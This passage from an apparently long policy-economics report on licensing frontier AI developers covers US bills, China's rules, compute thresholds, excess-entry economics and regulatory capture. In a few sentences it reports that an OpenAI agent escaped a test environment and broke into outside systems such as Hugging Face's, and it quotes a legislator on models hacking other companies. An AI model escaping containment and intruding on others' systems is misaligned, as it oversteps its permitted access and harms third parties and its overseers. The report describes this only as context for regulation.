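The bill does create licences, but for auditors. Each of the largest developers must hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. A new Commerce Department official may license an organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. The official must revoke the licence if the organisation loses its independence, if technology makes its methods obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected and it gave no warning. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation,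 argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this keeps the law flexible, because Congress doesn't have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date.

Under the bill, a shortage of auditors does not delay new companies in the way that slow licensing does in Bennett and Estrin's model. A developer must hire an auditor starting one year after the official first licenses one with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer reaches the top tier, whichever is later. If no suitable auditor exists, developers can operate without one. However, this means that the government could leave the largest developers unassessed by being slow to license auditors.

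### Permission for each model

The American government already influences when some models are released to the public, although no statute requires developers to ask permission. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with federal agencies on their most advanced models. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, the government uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the scheme covers.

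OpenAI had planned an open launch of its model GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, considers this de facto licensing. It also notes that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic, a competitor, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it may also have feared similar treatment if it refused.

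The lack of published rules is more troubling than a 12-day delay, which is trivial next to the years that drug approval takes. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reports that in August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models". If the benchmarks are secret and nobody has to give reasons, a developer has little basis for an appeal, and outsiders can't tell whether officials favor one company over another.

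Several senators wanted Congress to require testing by law. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026 Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing models before deployment. He introduced it the same day OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

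Two heads of AI companies have also proposed reviews of each model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for a regulator modelled on the FAA that would have the power from the start to block a release. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. While submission remained voluntary, a company that disliked the body's findings could release its model anyway.

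The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's blueprint under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate models before release but could not stop them from being released. The institute says this requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. It also questions the plan to create an industry of private assessors. With roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

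Congress received two stronger proposals in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The licence would apply to the model, though, so it is product approval. A company could train models for years without a licence and would need one only to release a model. Independent organisations would test the models.

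The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside frontier AI companies. The evaluators would test models before release and before internal use, since a model can escape or do damage before any customer sees it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties.

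SAFE AI goes further than the other bills in letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to keep humans meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill's biggest problem to be that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once.

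China already has a permission system. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials call this registration, but a covered service cannot properly launch until the authorities accept the filing. The rules set no compute threshold, and they exempt companies that use a model only for research or internally.

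Providers prepare the evidence under a technical standard from February 2024. They must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that undermines the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

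By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 services, 238 of them in that year. A market can evidently be crowded even when entry requires permission. But the list leaves out companies that withdrew or never applied, so it doesn't show how many the rules kept out. And because the system is mostly designed to control the content models produce for the public, it is weak evidence about whether a permit can prevent a catastrophe.

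### Power to stop a model without prior approval

Several proposals let a developer release a model without prior approval but allow the government to intervene. The July version of FRONTIER is the most detailed. It centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving someone non-public information that helps them make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

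If a verifier decides such a risk is present or impending, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day.

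Under an approval system, a slow or understaffed agency delays the developer, whereas under FRONTIER it delays government intervention, because the AI model stays available until the government acts. The American drug law of 1938 worked in a similar way. This arrangement is easier on newcomers, who would wait longest for approval even from an honest regulator, according to Carpenter's model. Its weakness is that an AI model can be copied or cause harm before the secretary acts.

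The July text also made these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. It would therefore have given the government a new power while making informal holds like the one on GPT-5.6 harder to justify on those grounds. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in the autumn, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today.

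A separate House bill from July would require developers to build a way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues regarded as serious contenders in December all leave stronger state laws in place. One is a revised FRONTIER that Trahan put forward without Obernolte, whose July version barred states from adding their own rules on the same subjects.

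### Duties to publish

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from State Sen. Scott Wiener's office, presents it as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The state doesn't approve the plan or the model, so a company that publishes a poor plan and follows it has probably complied.

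New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban, which was the provision closest to product approval. Illinois's SB 315 is also similar. Trahan's office names all three as the kind of state law that the July version of FRONTIER was meant to displace.

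In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, larger developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo twice-yearly audits by independent verification organisations. The draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, objected in a report carried by ArcaMax that the draft protected Americans too little to justify blocking state laws. Seven weeks later, the draft's provisions on frontier models became the basis of FRONTIER.

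FRONTIER sets different outside checks for two tiers of developer. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own plans. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial stake in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. For the largest developers, the licensed verifier would also assess whether the plan was adequate, which California's law doesn't require anyone to do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Because the bill gives no method for comparing the two, verifiers with different assumptions could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

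The table sorts the main proposals by what needs permission.

| Proposal or rule | What needs permission | Who decides | Can anyone refuse or stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | The developer | A new independent body | Yes, by withholding the licence |
| Federal practice since June 2026 | Formally nothing | The administration | Informally, by request |
| Amodei's plan | Each model | A regulator like the FAA | Yes |
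| Hassabis's plan | Nothing at first | A body funded by the industry | Not while it is voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Each model | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with outside testers | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Each model must meet federal standards | The Commerce Department, with its own testers | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing, though large developers must register | The commerce secretary | Only by emergency order |
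| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| China's rules | Each public service | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes |

### The reasons given, and the missing one

None of these proposals caps the number of developers. Their sponsors cite harm to the public, which has little to do with the waste of duplicated set-up costs and doesn't depend on how many companies are training similar models. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy said that developers should have to show they had done their homework before a powerful system went into wide use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote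 of threats to safety, national security and the economy, and of Congress's failure to regulate social media.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act appear to want more entry. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends the bill's spending thresholds because they let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape. A planner worried about excess entry would be reluctant to exempt newcomers, since each one duplicates the set-up costs of earlier entrants.

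Two proposals do restrict quantity in some way. SAFE AI's limits on the growth of capabilities or on development inputs could reduce what each company spends and so, as a side effect, duplication. A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would cap one kind of product at zero but would not limit how many companies could sell other kinds.

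The sponsors of the leading proposals have not publicly argued that licensing would reduce the duplicated costs of excess entry, so anyone who wants to defend licensing on those grounds will have to supply the economic argument. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that Congress has dozens of other AI bills before it, and one of them may mention duplicated costs.

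### Compute thresholds

Most of the laws and bills that set a threshold begin with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers commonly estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in California, New York and FRONTIER. If the developer then used another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total would pass FRONTIER's threshold, because FRONTIER counts those operations too.

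The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> became prominent in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept the number. Most of the American laws and bills also use revenue or spending to single out larger companies. The European Union presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission first.

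| Rule | Training operations | Test for the fuller duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER, July version: large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
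| FRONTIER, July version: very large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |

Computation has a practical advantage over other measures because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists. Computation was also a fair guide to capability when the best models were simply the biggest.

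Compute is now a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If FRONTIER had been in force and counted operations as Anthropic does, some of the most capable models in the world would not have been frontier models under the law.

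How much of FRONTIER would apply to a company whose model falls below the threshold depends on whether it has also trained, or started to train, a model above it. If it has, the company would have to report serious incidents and, if it were large enough, register, publish a plan and undergo audits. But the plan has to cover only its frontier models, the report at release is required only for those models, and the emergency orders can stop only those models. A company that had never started to train a model above the threshold would have no obligations under FRONTIER, whatever its models could do and however much it spent.

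Anthropic has an interest in which measure regulators adopt, but its statement is inconvenient for the company in one way, because lawmakers can learn from it that the existing thresholds miss its products. Kaplan also said that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high. This creates a second difficulty, because a regulator who cannot estimate training compute from outside has to rely on the developer's count.

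Altman told the Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a compute threshold would be the easiest to apply but might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. FRONTIER's July text allows the responsible official only to raise its threshold. The official must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" at each review. Better algorithms mean that a dangerous model now takes less computation to make, but the official could not lower the threshold in response. Under European law, the Commission can change the threshold in either direction and can designate a model that falls below it.

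A lower threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more harmless models. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

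### Revenue, spending and capability

Revenue thresholds protect small companies from the cost of plans and audits, but revenue can be a very bad measure of danger. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* pointed out that the June draft would not have covered Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company. The company was well funded and aimed to build extremely capable AI, but had no revenue.

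FRONTIER narrows this gap but does not close it. It lowers the revenue test for large developers from $500 million a year to a total of $50 million over three years, but a company counts as a large developer only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. A developer that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would only have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. It would not need a plan, audit or verifier until it met the revenue test, and by then it might have used a dangerous model internally for years. Dropping the revenue test would fix this and still exempt most start-ups, since few spend $1 billion in three years.

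Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed something close to that in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would choose which companies to regulate mainly by each company's spending on AI research and development, arguing that many of the risks come from a developer's activities as a whole rather than from any single model. FRONTIER measures spending too, but only after the compute test, so the spending test never applies to a company that makes frontier models with fewer operations than the compute test requires.

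The June executive order instead uses capability benchmarks. These could catch models that were cheap to train, which compute and spending thresholds can miss. But a developer can measure a model's abilities only after at least some of the training is done, so a capability test works better for permission to release than for permission to train. Keeping the benchmarks classified makes it harder for developers to train to the test, but it also prevents newcomers from knowing in advance whether the rules will apply to them. Companies that already work with the government are likely to have a better idea.

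## Whether the excess-entry argument applies to frontier AI

The market in the worked example attracted too many firms because each firm paid a large set-up cost, charged more than its running cost and took sales from the others. Frontier AI shares these features to some extent. But users also value differences between models, and developers learn from one another, and either of these can lead to too few firms instead of too many.

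### Set-up costs and repeated research

Frontier developers spend far more on creating models than on running them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It counted five companies at the computing frontier in late 2025. An unnecessary developer would waste a great deal of money, so the size of set-up costs points towards too many firms.

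The waste is smaller than the headline figures, though. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's stock-market filing listed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and that the company must pay 70% of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Much of that capacity will serve customers, and other developers could rent what Anthropic doesn't need. SpaceX already rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

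The models also assume a fixed set-up cost, whereas AI developers choose how much to spend, partly in response to their rivals. If a cap removed two of five developers, the other three might spend more to win the extra customers, or spend less because they face less competition. The worked market can't show which, because its set-up cost is always 1.

Much of the spending may go on work that other developers have already done. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget for 2024 went on the final training of models it released, compared with about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Developers keep many of their results secret, so several may pay for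 the same failed experiment.

Some repetition is useful. Suppose each developer has an even chance of solving a research problem. If they try independent approaches, a second developer raises the chance that somebody solves it from 50% to 75%, while a fifth raises it only from 94% to 97%. If they all try the same approach, the second adds nothing. Duplicated research therefore suggests there are too many developers, especially once several use similar methods. Denain and Wu's figures don't show how much the experiments overlap, so the size of this waste is unknown.

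### Prices and customers

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and serving customers cost it about 15% of that. When chips are scarce, serving one more customer may cost more than this average. But the gap between price and average cost is so wide that a developer almost certainly loses profit when it loses a sale, as the excess-entry argument requires.

Developers quickly take business from one another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can easily switch between models. A leading model typically lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the share it lost over its first year. Total spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold over the same year,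 so the typical model's revenue in dollars fell by only 8%. But its revenue might have grown with the market if rivals had stayed away, so they still cost it a great deal.

This points towards too many developers, but Zhang and colleagues also estimated an effect in the other direction. When a company improves its model, it takes profit from rivals, which makes the improvement worth less to society than to the company. It also gives customers benefits that it can't charge for, which makes the improvement worth more to society. With three equal leading developers and standard assumptions about demand and pricing, the ratio between the two effects is

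profit taken from rivals ÷ benefit not charged for = (1 − s<sub>0</sub> − s) ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is each leading developer's market share, 0.27, and s<sub>0</sub> is the share of everyone else, 0.19. The ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74. Because it is below one, developers invest too little in better models. Other plausible assumptions about prices gave ratios between 0.15 and 0.89, also below one.

This is the most direct evidence against applying the excess-entry argument to AI, but it concerns how much existing developers invest. A regulator would want to know whether a sixth developer should enter. A newcomer has to build an entire research programme, which could cost more than customers would gain from it. The estimate also leaves out harm to the public and covers only customers who switch easily.

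Customers also seem to value variety. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that popular apps on OpenRouter used several models at once. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people used its previous model less, but use of rival models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained many users without visibly drawing them from comparable models. Zhang and colleagues' data are better evidence on how much business new models take from rivals, because Fradkin examined only three releases over a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers take five to six weeks to make half of their adjustment to a new release, so some of the switching may have happened after Fradkin's data ended.

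Large companies appear to behave similarly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey figures showing that only 11% of corporate teams changed their AI supplier in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. It concludes that companies usually add suppliers and rarely replace them. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that price alone explains little about which models people use. A cap could therefore exclude a model that some customers value far above its price, and this benefit from variety is a reason to expect too few developers rather than too many.

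### Knowledge that spreads

AI developers can copy much of what their rivals discover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes using several times less computing. Companies can also train on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation), which may reduce the computing they need several-fold. But Epoch AI doubts that such shortcuts can make up for having a tenth of the computing, roughly the position of many Chinese developers. Leading companies can also copy ideas from smaller ones, and even a follower that knows exactly what to do needs months to train its model.

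Copying weakens the case for restricting entry in two ways. First, a follower that learns from others repeats less of their research, so its entry wastes less. Second, a pioneer can't charge for everything its rivals learn from it, so too few companies may be willing to go first, or those that do may spend too little.

Entry by followers can still be wasteful. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a rule that forces a developer to make its model more open, which can bring in a second company. In some cases the rule lowers welfare because the second company's entry cost exceeds the benefit of having it in the market.

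The number of frontier developers may also fall without regulation. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading companies, but economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market later. A cap set today could end up protecting the surviving companies, even though their number would have fallen without it.

The evidence doesn't establish that there are too many frontier developers. Excess entry is possible because developers have set-up costs and high margins, and entrants take sales from rivals. But entrants also add variety, and rivals can copy their work, which makes excess entry less likely. The one direct estimate suggests that developers invest too little. On these grounds alone, a government has little reason to limit their number.

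### What a fee could change

A government that wanted fewer developers anyway would need to charge an enormous fee. In the worked market, the fee that holds the number of firms at three is between 1.56 and 3 times the set-up cost. Anthropic's research computing in early 2026 cost about $19 billion a year. If we treat that as the set-up cost and assume the same proportions, each developer would pay between about $30 billion and $58 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the half-year was $1.62 billion, according to Tully, though it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The worked market's proportions don't fit an industry whose investors are paying for profits they expect years from now.

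A more ordinary fee would have little effect on the largest companies. A $10 million charge would equal about 0.1% of Anthropic's spending on research computing over six months, but 7% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year. A fee also would not reliably select the most efficient developers, because companies with rich investors or a profitable parent could pay it even if their costs were high.

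Timing also limits how much a fee can save. A fee saves the most if it stops a developer before it builds data centres and signs contracts, but at that stage the need for capital already stops almost everyone. Once a developer has made those commitments, forcing it out saves little unless somebody else can use the capacity.

Some economists have considered subsidizing firms' computing, which is the opposite of charging them to enter. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a market of AI providers and the companies that build products on their technology. It finds that computing subsidies can benefit consumers, providers and those companies when computing and data preparation are cheap. Taxpayers would pay for the subsidies, so total surplus wouldn't necessarily rise. But the finding shows that the case for charging newcomers is far from settled, even among economists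 who study AI markets.

### What compliance costs

Researchers have estimated in detail what the European Union's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, would cost companies. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a research group that usually opposes strict technology rules, calculated that a small company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Renda and two co-authors replied that companies with an existing quality system would pay much less and that most AI products would not count as high-risk.

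Even €400,000 is less than 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in six months, and about 0.3% of MiniMax's yearly spending on it. But it is 40% of the budget of a start-up with €1 million.

Rules for frontier developers would cost more, because they require specialist testing, security and outside audits. Suppose they cost each developer $50 million a year. That would equal about 0.3% of what Anthropic spends on research computing, but over a third of what MiniMax spends. Exemptions for smaller companies help, but the burden relative to spending would then be heaviest for companies just above the threshold. A company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's test of $1 billion over three years would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, so $50 million would add 15%.

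Delay may hurt a developer more than paperwork does. On OpenRouter, a leading model loses about 7% of its revenue share each week, mostly because rivals release better ones. If a 30-day review held up one company but none of its competitors, its model would reach the market with roughly a quarter less share than it would have without the delay. If the review delayed everyone equally, the companies would keep about the same relative positions and customers would wait a month longer. A regulator that takes longer over unfamiliar companies, as in Carpenter's model, could therefore seriously harm a newcomer even if it charged no fee.

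### Adding harm to the worked market

Most supporters of AI licensing justify it by the danger to people who neither make nor buy the models, which the calculations so far leave out. Suppose each active firm in the market in the worked example imposes an expected harm of h on these outsiders, in the same units as total surplus. With the seven firms that enter under free entry, total surplus minus this harm is 24.5 − 7h. The table shows how large h must be before various restrictions do better than free entry, including some that a captured regulator might choose.

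| Restriction | Total surplus after harm | Better than free entry if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| Three licences, firms compete and waste nothing on lobbying | 27 − 3h | 0 (better even without harm) |
| One licence | 23 − h | 0.25 |
| Three licences, firms collude | 21 − 3h | 0.875 |
| Three licences, firms compete but waste all their rents on lobbying | 18 − 3h | 1.625 |
| No firms allowed | 0 | 3.5 |

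A protected monopoly does better than free entry once each firm's expected harm exceeds a quarter of its set-up cost, and three firms that use their licences to collude do better once the harm exceeds seven-eighths. Large external harm can therefore justify even a captured restriction, although one free of capture would be better. With h at 1, for example, three competing licensees yield 24, three colluding ones yield 18, and free entry yields 17.5.

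The result depends on harm rising with the number of firms, which researchers dispute. A constant h for each firm is also a simplification. If every developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, seven developers would have a 6.8% chance between them, close to the 7% given by adding up the risks. If each had a 50% chance, three would have an 87.5% chance and seven 99.2%, so cutting seven developers to three would achieve much less than the formula implies. If all developers used the same flawed method, their models might fail in the same way whether there were three or seven, and a cap would then reduce competition without reducing the danger much.

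More developers could also make each one more dangerous by encouraging it to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If the number of developers doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given level of research effort, each developer races harder as the number grows. If every developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as the number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

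*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar pattern among companies that replace workers with AI. Automation reduces the spending that all the companies depend on, and excess entry makes this worse by splitting the market among more of them.

Gan's model also suggests a better remedy than capping the number of developers. With three developers racing, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 75%, and a common limit on the share of computing they use for research cuts it to about 4% with all three still operating. The 75% comes from a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk, and the model assumes that more time makes AI safer because safety research continues. Still, if speed causes much of the danger, slowing developers down addresses it more directly than reducing how many there are.

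Having very few developers may bring dangers of its own. Korinek and Vipra discuss how concentration in the market for highly capable AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. Harm might therefore fall as the number of developers drops from seven to three, then rise as it drops to one. If so, the table makes the single licence look better than it is.

The regulator could also charge each firm for the harm it is expected to cause. If h is 0.5 and every firm pays 0.5, five firms remain and total surplus after harm is 23.6, compared with 21 under free entry. A cap of three would yield 25.5, because the charge covers the harm to outsiders but not the sales that firms take from each other. Unlike a simple cap, though, a charge that fell as a developer became safer would give developers a reason to reduce h. But nobody knows how to measure h precisely for a frontier developer.

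A safety standard can reduce h directly, but it uses up real resources. Suppose h is 1 and the regulator can impose either a fee of 0.5 or a standard that costs each firm 0.5 to meet. Both leave five firms in the market. The fee yields a total surplus of 21.1. If the standard doesn't improve safety, it yields 18.6, which is still above the 17.5 under free entry because the standard drives out two firms. If it cuts each firm's harm from 1 to 0.2, it yields 22.6.

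The standard costs 0.5 per firm, so it is better than the fee only if it prevents more than 0.5 of harm per firm. Reducing the number of developers doesn't justify the standard, since a fee could do that too. If the $50 million standard in the earlier example applied to five developers, it would have to prevent at least $250 million of expected harm a year. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, that means reducing its yearly probability by at least 0.025 percentage points. This would be easy to achieve if such a disaster is a realistic possibility and the tests can detect the danger, but impossible if the tests miss it.

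### Developers beyond the licence

A national licence covers only the developers that a government can reach. If the American government licensed three firms in the worked example and four foreign ones took the remaining places, there would still be seven firms and total surplus would still be 24.5 − 7h. If the foreign firms were less careful than the American ones they replaced, the licence would make things worse. The government could stop foreign firms from selling in America, but harm from an accident or a cyberattack could still cross the border.

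But foreign developers can't easily replace American ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also expected American limits on chip exports to hold Chinese companies back for the next few years. If only one foreign firm filled the gap, the market in the worked example would have four firms and a total surplus of 26.7 − 4h, which is still higher than under free entry.

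Open-weight models are harder to contain because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A licence can stop a domestic company from publishing one, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. *State of AI* found that open models sometimes handled over 30% of the text processed on OpenRouter. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that new frontier capabilities would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A licence that raised the price of American models would also encourage customers to switch to open models.

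Openness might also reduce the danger from racing. In Gan's model, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this because they come late, leave out some research and also help foreign rivals.

If a danger requires the newest model and a great deal of computing, a national licence could delay it by perhaps a year, until others caught up. The delay would help if governments and software makers used it to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. Restricting the number of new developers would do almost nothing about dangers that last year's open models already pose.

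## Evidence of capture in AI rule-making, and safeguards against it

In the worked example, large harm to outsiders can justify licensing even by a captured agency, but only if licensing reduces that harm. A captured agency might protect the leading developers and ignore their risks, or do almost nothing. We therefore need to know how likely capture is and how it would affect the rules.

Proving capture is difficult. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which he edited with Moss, Carpenter argued that an accuser must first say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. Most research on capture in AI documents the industry's efforts. Much less is known about their effects, partly because the United States still has few binding rules for developers.

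### What experts described in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four sets of experts in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

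| Channel | How it works | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, trade associations | 13 |
| Academic ties | Funding research, supplying computing power, hiring scholars | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
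| Status | Policymakers' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media | Sponsored content, joint events, friendships with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for campaigns, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda simply by telling Congress that any regulation would hand victory to China. More constructively, they publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for legislation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' privacy and safety techniques serve a similar purpose, because they influence what the law treats as an adequate precaution.

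Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that developers were trying to build barriers to entry. One reasoned that developers had yet to make money from their products, but Anthropic's revenue since then weakens that argument. The other said that a regulatory barrier adds nothing when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is more persuasive, and it matches Ramanna's argument that firms with a large natural advantage don't need the state to keep rivals out. But it doesn't explain why such firms wouldn't use regulation to burden their existing smaller rivals.

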